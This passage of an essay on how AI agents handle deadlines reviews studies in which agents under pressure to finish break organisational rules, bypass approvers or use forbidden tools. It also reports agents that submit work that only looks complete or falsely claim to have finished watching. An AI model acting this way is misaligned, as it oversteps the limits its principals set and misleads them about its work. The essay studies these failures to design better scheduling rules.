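The rate of serious violations ranged from 0% of runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Li and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario, one that ordered the agent to achieve the result and one that only described the result as desirable. The order made little difference, with violations in about 33% of runs with it and 29% without it, averaged over the models. Both versions included a target, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the models would have broken the rules without one.

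In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with and without pressure. They built seven simulated organisations with staff directories, documents and work tools, and gave agents jobs that they couldn't fully complete without breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures, but the payment tool shows only one and the person who could sign is away until the task ends. The agent should therefore do what the rule allows, stop and report.

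In the runs with pressure, the prompt told the agent to see the task through and not leave it unfinished. If the agent stopped early, the harness sent it back to work, up to six times. The agents had no deadline. Across 12 open models, the rate of violations changed as follows:

| Where the agent found the rule | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
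| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. In half of the tasks where an agent broke the rule only under pressure, it did so before the harness had sent any reminder, so the opening instructions were enough to cause the violation.

In 98.3% of the cases where agents under pressure broke a document rule, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample that another model reviewed, 89% of the agents had stated the rule in their reasoning before breaking it. Agents often broke the rules by using an emergency option that was reserved for other situations.

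These results make it harder to attribute rule-breaking to deadlines alone. "Finish this by five" combines a time limit with an instruction to finish, and Lee and colleagues show that the instruction to finish can increase rule-breaking on its own. The invoice agent might approve its own corrections just to finish the task, even without a deadline. Rule-breaking was much less common when the rules were in the user's instructions, which suggests an easy precaution. If the manager wants a colleague to approve the corrections, she should say so in her request as well as in the office handbook.

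### Attempts to vary time pressure itself

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents under six kinds of pressure, including time pressure. Each scenario gave an agent two tools for the same job and warned it that one was harmful and forbidden. The permitted tool always returned an error. Up to 12 messages then raised the pressure step by step.

Averaged over 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure was applied and in 46.4% of those with time pressure. Other kinds of pressure, such as financial losses or threats to the agent's own survival, led to averages between 42.8% and 49.0%. When asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models almost always said no, so ignorance doesn't explain the violations.

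The increase looks like strong evidence against deadlines, but the design has several problems:

- The messages about time moved the deadline from more than six months away to less than an hour. They also raised the stakes, the urgency and the frequency of monitoring, so the deadline never changed on its own.
- The permitted tool never worked, so an agent with unlimited time couldn't have finished the job honestly either.
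- The baseline gave an agent at most 12 turns in which to use the forbidden tool, while a full run with pressure gave it up to 156. Some agents might have switched tools after enough errors without any messages about time.

All the models are also old by current standards. Sehwag and colleagues showed that escalating messages about time, together with repeated failure, led many of those models to break a rule, but didn't isolate the effect of the deadline.

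The negotiation experiments come closer to isolating the effect of a time cue, because Sehgal and colleagues kept the time limit the same and got more deals by repeatedly telling agents to act with urgency. But more deals don't necessarily mean the agents cut corners, since accepting a reasonable offer before time runs out is good judgment. To detect corner-cutting, researchers would need to give an agent a minimum acceptable salary and see whether urgency led it to accept less.

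Hyndman and Bisin's repeat of the proofreading study offers a useful comparison with people. Its deadlines left participants plenty of time and made no detectable difference to the number of errors they found. This is what we would expect if quality depends on how much time people spend and a comfortable deadline has little effect on that time. But the study could have missed a modest effect, and its result doesn't apply to people who are rushed.

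### Rushing as the context fills up

An agent can also run short of space in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Some models change their behaviour when they appear to believe the window is nearly full. Researchers call this "context anxiety", though the term doesn't imply any feeling. Fortune (2025) reported an early example from the AI company Cognition, which found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it believed space was running out, even if it had plenty left.

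If Cognition was right, this is close to a case where an agent is told it has two hours for a 40-minute job. The limit left enough room for the work, so the poor work must have come from how the agent responded to the limit. But this was one company's observation of a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

*Lost in Context* (2026) looked for signs of the same worry in the reasoning that models wrote while solving puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network. Reasoning with these signs tended to be shorter and was markedly less likely to reach a correct answer. This correlation doesn't show that the worry caused the errors, since a hard puzzle could make a model both comment on its limits and get the answer wrong.

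*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) provides better evidence that models react to limits too early. In its tests, models decided when to compact their context by replacing older text with something shorter. Kimi first compacted at a median of 84% of the available space when told to consider it only once 85% was in use, but at 29% without that instruction. In a similar test with a larger limit, DeepSeek's figure fell from 83% to 40% when the instruction was removed.

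Compacting early can make an agent lose information it needs later, though it isn't necessarily a shortcut. The researchers suggest that the behavior may come more from training to keep contexts short than from a reaction to a limit. One line of instructions largely corrected it in Kimi and DeepSeek.

Some agents also close a task too early as they approach their final submission. *Polished but Unresolved* (2026) describes agents that submit work that looks complete but doesn't meet every requirement. The researchers found a matching pattern in the models' internal activity, and altering that activity changed the agents' behaviour. Stating the requirements more clearly and linking them to specific actions also reduced the problem. The researchers don't claim to have found the whole cause, and their finding may not apply to deadlines, since an agent can near the end of a task without running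 out of time.

### Limits also prevent waste

Evidence supports the argument that an agent with no limit wastes time and money. In the laboratory decisions without a deadline, low-effort thinking reduced Haiku's average loss relative to the best possible choice from 0.268 to 0.057 points. Barazandeh and colleagues detected no further improvement at medium or high effort. High effort cost about 36% more than low effort, and the slowest 1% of answers took at least 14.2 seconds, compared with 8.6 at low effort.

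Extra persistence can be useless or even harmful. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, pressure to finish raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41. Every task had a point at which the agent should have stopped, so much of the additional work was either futile or a way around the rule. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, the longest working times improved scores on only about a quarter of tasks.

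However, saving effort sometimes means giving up results, as Lin and colleagues found when they calculated the effect of stopping runs at the first sign of failure. These findings also support budgets more than deadlines. A cap on tool calls would have limited the futile work in Lee and colleagues' organisations, but an end-of-month deadline would not have.

### How strong is the case against arbitrary deadlines?

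It is well established that a deadline too short for the work can make an agent's results worse, and that some models break rules when given a target or told to finish. An arbitrary deadline may plausibly cause corner-cutting by itself, but this is unproven. None of these experiments gave agents a task they could complete honestly, compared no deadline with a generous one, and then checked the work for shortcuts.

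There is even less evidence about deadlines that agents invent. GPT-5.6 Sol tends to stop after about thirty minutes on programming tasks. This could reflect an invented deadline, or the model may have stopped because it judged the work good enough.

Researchers could adapt Lee and colleagues' organisations to test whether deadlines make agents bypass the approver. They could have the missing approver return the next morning, tell some agents to finish by five o'clock today, and give the others no deadline. An agent that respects the rule would miss the arbitrary deadline, explain why, and complete the payment the next day. If agents with the deadline bypassed the approver more often than those without it, the deadline would be the cause, because every agent could have completed the payment with approval by waiting.

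## Rules for acting when no deadline is given

When the manager asks the agent to move the invoices "when you get a chance", the agent could ask her for a date. This rule is the most likely to uncover a real deadline, because the manager may know that the host will close the old servers on 31 March and not have thought to mention it. But she may also say "Friday" because she feels she ought to name a date, and the agent then has an arbitrary deadline. The agent would learn more by asking what would go wrong if the invoices were still in the old archive next month.

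Questions also take up the manager's time, and she may not answer them. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to seek clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but says that asking more clarifying questions than a simple agentic task needs makes Claude annoying. The agent can handle both problems by proposing a time, such as "I'll do this on Thursday afternoon unless you'd like it sooner", and going ahead if she says nothing.

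A five-minute task is often not worth scheduling, so an agent could do every short task as soon as it arrives. This stops small jobs from piling up in notes that a later session may never read, and it reduces total waiting time. Suppose five two-minute requests and one hour-long request arrive together. The six requests wait a total of 30 minutes to be started if the agent does the short ones first, compared with 320 minutes if it starts with the long one.

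However, a steady supply of short requests can keep a long job, such as moving four thousand invoices, waiting forever. The agent could split the move into batches of forty. If the whole move takes a little over eight hours, each batch takes about five minutes and counts as short. The rule also relies on the agent's forecasts of its own running time, which are often far off.

A more careful rule is to estimate how much harm each day of delay does, and to act once the expected harm of waiting exceeds the expected benefit. Suppose staff lose ten minutes every working day because they have to search two archives. On Monday, the agent finds that the import tool garbles dates. Staff would need two hours to correct them by hand, but the tool's maker has promised a repair by Thursday. Waiting until then loses 30 minutes of staff time and saves 120 if the repair comes, so it is worthwhile if the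 chance of a repair is above 25%. If the maker misses that date and promises the repair for the following Thursday, waiting again would lose another 50 minutes, so the chance would have to be above about 42%. An agent that has seen the maker break two promises might reasonably estimate a lower chance and go ahead with the import.

This rule prevents both hasty starts and aimless waiting, as long as the estimates are roughly right. It doesn't help when a day's delay does no measurable harm. A folder of old newsletters may be worth tidying at some point, but the agent never has a reason to do it on a particular day. An agent that assumes all undated tasks are like this will defer them all.

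### Starvation and ageing

An agent may never reach low-ranked work, such as invoices, if higher-ranked work keeps arriving, whether it ranks tasks by due date, by how long they take or by the harm of delay. Computer scientists call this starvation. In an operating system, starvation occurs when a program is ready to run but never gets the processor because higher-priority programs keep taking it.

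Some current agent software could starve a task in the same way. Codex lets a user set a goal for the agent to keep pursuing. According to gu-log's *OpenAI's Codex Goals Guide* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's guide to the feature, Codex considers continuing only if the thread is idle, the user has sent nothing new, no other work is pending and some budget remains. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes a built-in maintenance routine in Claude Code that looks for bugs and simplifies code only when nothing else is pending. Both rules sensibly put the user first, and a single programmer's agent will have idle time, but an agent that serves a busy office might have none.

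Operating systems commonly prevent starvation by ageing, which means raising a program's priority the longer it waits. Suppose every dated request has priority 10, while the invoices start at 1 and gain 0.5 a day. After *d* days, their priority is

1 + 0.5*d*

which reaches 10 on day 18. If the agent settles ties in favour of the older task, it starts on the invoices that day. Otherwise it starts on day 19, when they reach 10.5.

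Nobody has named a date, but the ageing rate effectively sets one. If the invoices gained 0.25 a day, they would draw level on day 36 instead of day 18. Someone has to choose the rate, and unless it reflects how the harm of delay grows, day 18 is as arbitrary as "by Friday". One advantage of ageing over a deadline is that it affects only when the agent starts, so the agent has no reason to rush once it is working on the invoices.

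Ageing causes trouble when many tasks gain priority at the same time. Suppose the manager assigns sixty undated jobs on the same Monday, each about as long as an ordinary request, and the agent can complete twenty tasks a day. On day 18, all sixty reach the same priority as dated requests. The agent spends the next three days on them alone, leaving sixty dated requests unanswered, which may include the payroll figures. If twenty new requests keep arriving every day, the agent never clears the resulting backlog.

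A designer can soften this by reserving two of the twenty daily places for old tasks. The agent then spreads the sixty jobs over thirty days and finishes them on day 47. Two dated requests a day still slip, because ageing reallocates the agent's time without adding to it. At that point the agent should tell the manager that it has more work than it can do, so she can decide what to drop.

Ageing also raises a task's priority regardless of its importance. If payroll has priority 20, the invoices and the folder of newsletters both reach that level on day 38. The designer could cap undated tasks at 15, but enough work ranked above 15 would then starve them again. That is the right outcome for a hospital's agent that always has urgent referrals to handle.

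An agent can also use a task's age just to flag it. Clawbolt, an assistant from Mozilla AI, runs quick database checks on a timer and calls a language model only when needed. The documentation page *Heartbeat* describes one check that looks for estimates that have stayed in draft for more than 24 hours. An office agent could similarly flag undated tasks older than two weeks, without letting them displace other tasks.

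### Budgets and expiry

Ageing makes an agent start but doesn't prevent endless checking, which a budget limits. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes /goal as a loop that runs until Codex judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. When the budget is nearly gone, the harness inserts a prompt that shows the agent what remains. The agent then summarises its progress and the remaining work instead of attempting major new changes (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI /goal*).

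With a rule like this, the agent that skipped the faded invoices could stop honestly by reporting that it had moved three thousand and that a thousand remained, many of them hard to read. But a half-finished move can be worse than none, because staff no longer know which archive holds a particular bill. The agent should move one year's invoices at a time and stop only between years. It also has to save enough of its budget to write the report, which is difficult for agents that underestimate how many tokens they need.

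A task can also expire, provided the agent gives notice first. This keeps the list from filling up with work that nobody wants any more, such as some of the tasks that Hazel_OC dropped. Under a strict version of this rule, Claude Code runs a recurring task one last time seven days after the user creates it, then deletes it. Anthropic says this limits how long a forgotten loop can run.

OpenClaw, another personal agent, used to set expiry times for promises that nobody had scheduled. If the user turned the feature on, a background process searched conversations for implied follow-ups, such as the agent saying it would get back to the user once something changed. OpenClaw gave each follow-up a time window and by default delivered no more than three a day. The user could dismiss a follow-up, and others could be snoozed or expire. This came close to a general system for undated work, but OpenClaw's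 *Automation* reports that version 2026.8.1 removed the feature and discarded the stored follow-ups. The documentation now directs users to create an explicit job for any reminder.

An agent should take the manager's silence as permission to drop a task only when dropping it would do little harm. Expiry therefore suits tidying the newsletters but not the invoices. If the manager is on holiday when the notice about the invoices arrives, the agent drops a job she still wants done, and she may find out only when the old servers close. An agent could also use expiry to get rid of any task by ignoring it for long enough.

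### How agent systems store tasks and wake up

Ageing, review dates and expiry work only if something later wakes the agent and reminds it of the task. On Cloudflare's platform for running agents, an idle agent shuts down after about 70 to 140 seconds, and any unfinished work stops. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* explains that the platform keeps scheduled jobs in a database, so they survive restarts. Each job specifies which piece of the agent's code to run and when. The developer can set the timing as a delay in seconds, a date, a calendar rule such as "every day at eight", or a fixed interval.

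"When you get a chance" fits none of these, so a developer has to turn the request into a specific time or store it elsewhere. A developer can keep an agent awake during long work, but a crash or software update would still stop the agent. For work that must finish, Cloudflare recommends a scheduled job or a separate workflow system.

Claude Code's scheduler checks for due tasks every second and adds them to a low-priority queue, which runs after Claude finishes its current turn. If a task comes due several times during one long turn, it runs once afterwards. When the user doesn't set an interval, Claude chooses a delay between one minute and one hour after each run and prints its reason. If Claude neither schedules another run nor ends the loop, the harness wakes it once more about 20 minutes later. If Claude again does neither, the harness ends the loop.

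These tasks belong to a session and run only while Claude Code is open. Resuming a closed session restores most recurring tasks that haven't expired, but not a one-off reminder whose time has passed. If the office agent sets a reminder to move the invoices at 8 p.m. and someone closes the session at 6 p.m., resuming it the next morning won't bring the reminder back. Anthropic offers cloud and desktop scheduling for tasks that must run without an open session.

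OpenClaw can recover a job that it missed during a restart, and its history records separately whether a job ran, whether its result reached the user, and whether the whole request is complete. These separate records are useful for the invoices because a nightly job could run for months without moving any of them. The Hermes agent starts a fresh session for each scheduled job, according to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*. The stored instruction therefore has to include whatever the agent can't look up, such as which archive to use and how many times it has already put the job off.

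This documentation mostly advises giving undated work a time. OpenClaw lets users write standing orders, permanent instructions loaded into every session. An order such as "keep the archive tidy" affects what the agent does once it is running, but doesn't start the agent. OpenClaw therefore recommends combining standing orders with scheduled jobs.

### When to look again

An agent with a standing duty, such as watching an inbox for complaints, needs a rule for when to check next. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* (2025) describes SentinelStep, which Microsoft built for such duties. SentinelStep turns the duty into a loop with three parts: the actions that collect the information, the condition that ends the watch, and the interval between checks. The user can change any of these before the agent starts.

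SentinelStep guesses the first interval from the task, so email gets a different interval from quarterly earnings. It then adjusts the interval to what it observes. A simple model shows what a good interval depends on. Let *k* be the price of one check, *W* the average number of minutes until the next complaint, and *h* the harm done by each minute of delay in noticing it. With a check every *T* minutes, the expected total is

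*kW*/*T* + *hT*/2

because the agent makes about *W*/*T* checks and notices the complaint *T*/2 minutes late on average. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2*kW*/*h*). If a check costs 2 cents, complaints come about every eight hours, and each minute of delay costs half a cent, the agent should check about once an hour. If complaints came a quarter as often, it should check about every two hours.

Long watches also fill a model's context. SentinelStep saves the agent's state after the first check and starts every later check from that state, so the hundredth check carries no more history than the second. The saved state still contains the starting point for an instruction such as "tell me when three more emails arrive", but the agent loses anything else it noticed between checks unless the harness stores it separately.

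In Microsoft's first tests, agents did well on monitoring tasks of up to a minute with or without SentinelStep. SentinelStep raised the success rate from 5.6% to 33.3% at one hour and from 5.6% to 38.9% at two hours, though agents still failed most of these longer tasks. Microsoft Research gives no sample size. The smallest number of runs that fits these percentages is 18 per condition, which would mean one success at each length without SentinelStep, and six at one hour and seven at two hours with it. If there were only 18, the one-hour difference alone could be due to chance.

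*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same laboratory, tested a related idea on 100 new monitoring tasks in ten simulated web applications. Agents had either a tool that sleeps for a set number of seconds or a tool that waits for a condition. The waiting tool compares the page with an earlier copy about once a second and calls the model only when something new appears. The results for GPT-5.4 were as follows.

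| | Waiting tool | Sleep tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of up to 10 minutes: completed | 75 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Tasks of up to 10 minutes: median cost | $0.23 | $1.17 |
| Tasks of up to 40 minutes: completed | 69 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
| Tasks of up to 40 minutes: median cost | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Tasks of up to 40 minutes: median time to react | 55 seconds | 39 seconds |

The difference in token use is much clearer than the difference in success. With the sleep tool, agents often slept for only five or ten seconds at a time, and they used more tokens each time they woke.

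In the longer tests, most failures with the sleep tool happened because the agent gave up too early. In 20 of the 100 tasks, the agent watches for an event that never happens, and it passes only if it is still watching at the end. In the ten-minute tests, GPT-5.4 passed 19 of these 20 tasks with the waiting tool and 14 with the sleep tool. In some of the failures, it stopped watching and reported that it had looked and found nothing, as if it had been asked to check only once.

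GPT-5.4 did worse with the waiting tool than with the sleep tool (50% success versus 60%) on tasks that required some action during the watch, such as opening each chat to look for an attachment. For two weaker models, the choice of tool made almost no difference to overall success. Maldaner and colleagues note that they chose the timing of events artificially, so an agent couldn't use knowledge of when emails normally arrive.

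### A date to decide or a date to finish

An agent can set its own date for an undated task, but it has to know whether that date is for completion or review. It must finish the task by a completion date. On a review date, it must look at the task again and decide whether to do it, wait longer, ask the manager or propose dropping it.

A review date is usually a better choice than a completion date, because a badly chosen one does less harm. An agent that checks a task too early wastes a minute, but one that sets a bad completion date may skip a thousand invoices to meet it. That danger is unproven, though a completion date does add pressure to finish.

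Agents may also act as if work is urgent when it isn't. In O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship So I Asked It Why*, a developer describes using Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to plan releases of an open-source project. The developer had told the model that there was no deadline and that every outstanding fix would go into the current release, but the model kept pushing to ship. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

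Completion dates work well when the agent will have something usable whenever it stops. The staff guide is an example, since the harness can send out the latest draft. Completion dates are riskier for the invoices, where an incomplete job can be mistaken for a complete one.

Review dates prevent an agent from forgetting a task, but their main weakness is that they can't, on their own, prevent it from deferring the task indefinitely. An agent that has a reason to put off the invoices on 1 June may have the same reason on 1 July. The donor who reconsidered every fifty years kept every appointment but never spent the money. A manager who sees a record of punctual reviews could even be reassured that someone is dealing with the task.

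The harness should therefore limit how often the agent can postpone a task, and the agent shouldn't be able to change that limit. For example, the harness could halve the delay each time. An agent that defers the invoices for 16 days, then 8, 4, 2 and 1, has used up its deferrals after 31 days. The harness could also require a new reason for each deferral, such as the promised repair to the import tool. Once the agent has no deferrals left, it must either start the task or hand the decision to the manager, along with the number of deferrals and the reason for each.

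This limit is itself a deadline, and day 31 is as arbitrary as the agent's original hour. But the agent only has to make a decision by day 31, and it can always do that honestly. Even if it can't move four thousand invoices by then, it can always tell the manager that it has put the job off five times and explain why. She can then give it a real deadline, free some of its time or cancel the job. If she doesn't reply, the agent should keep the invoices on its list and ask again, because she hasn't released it from the task.
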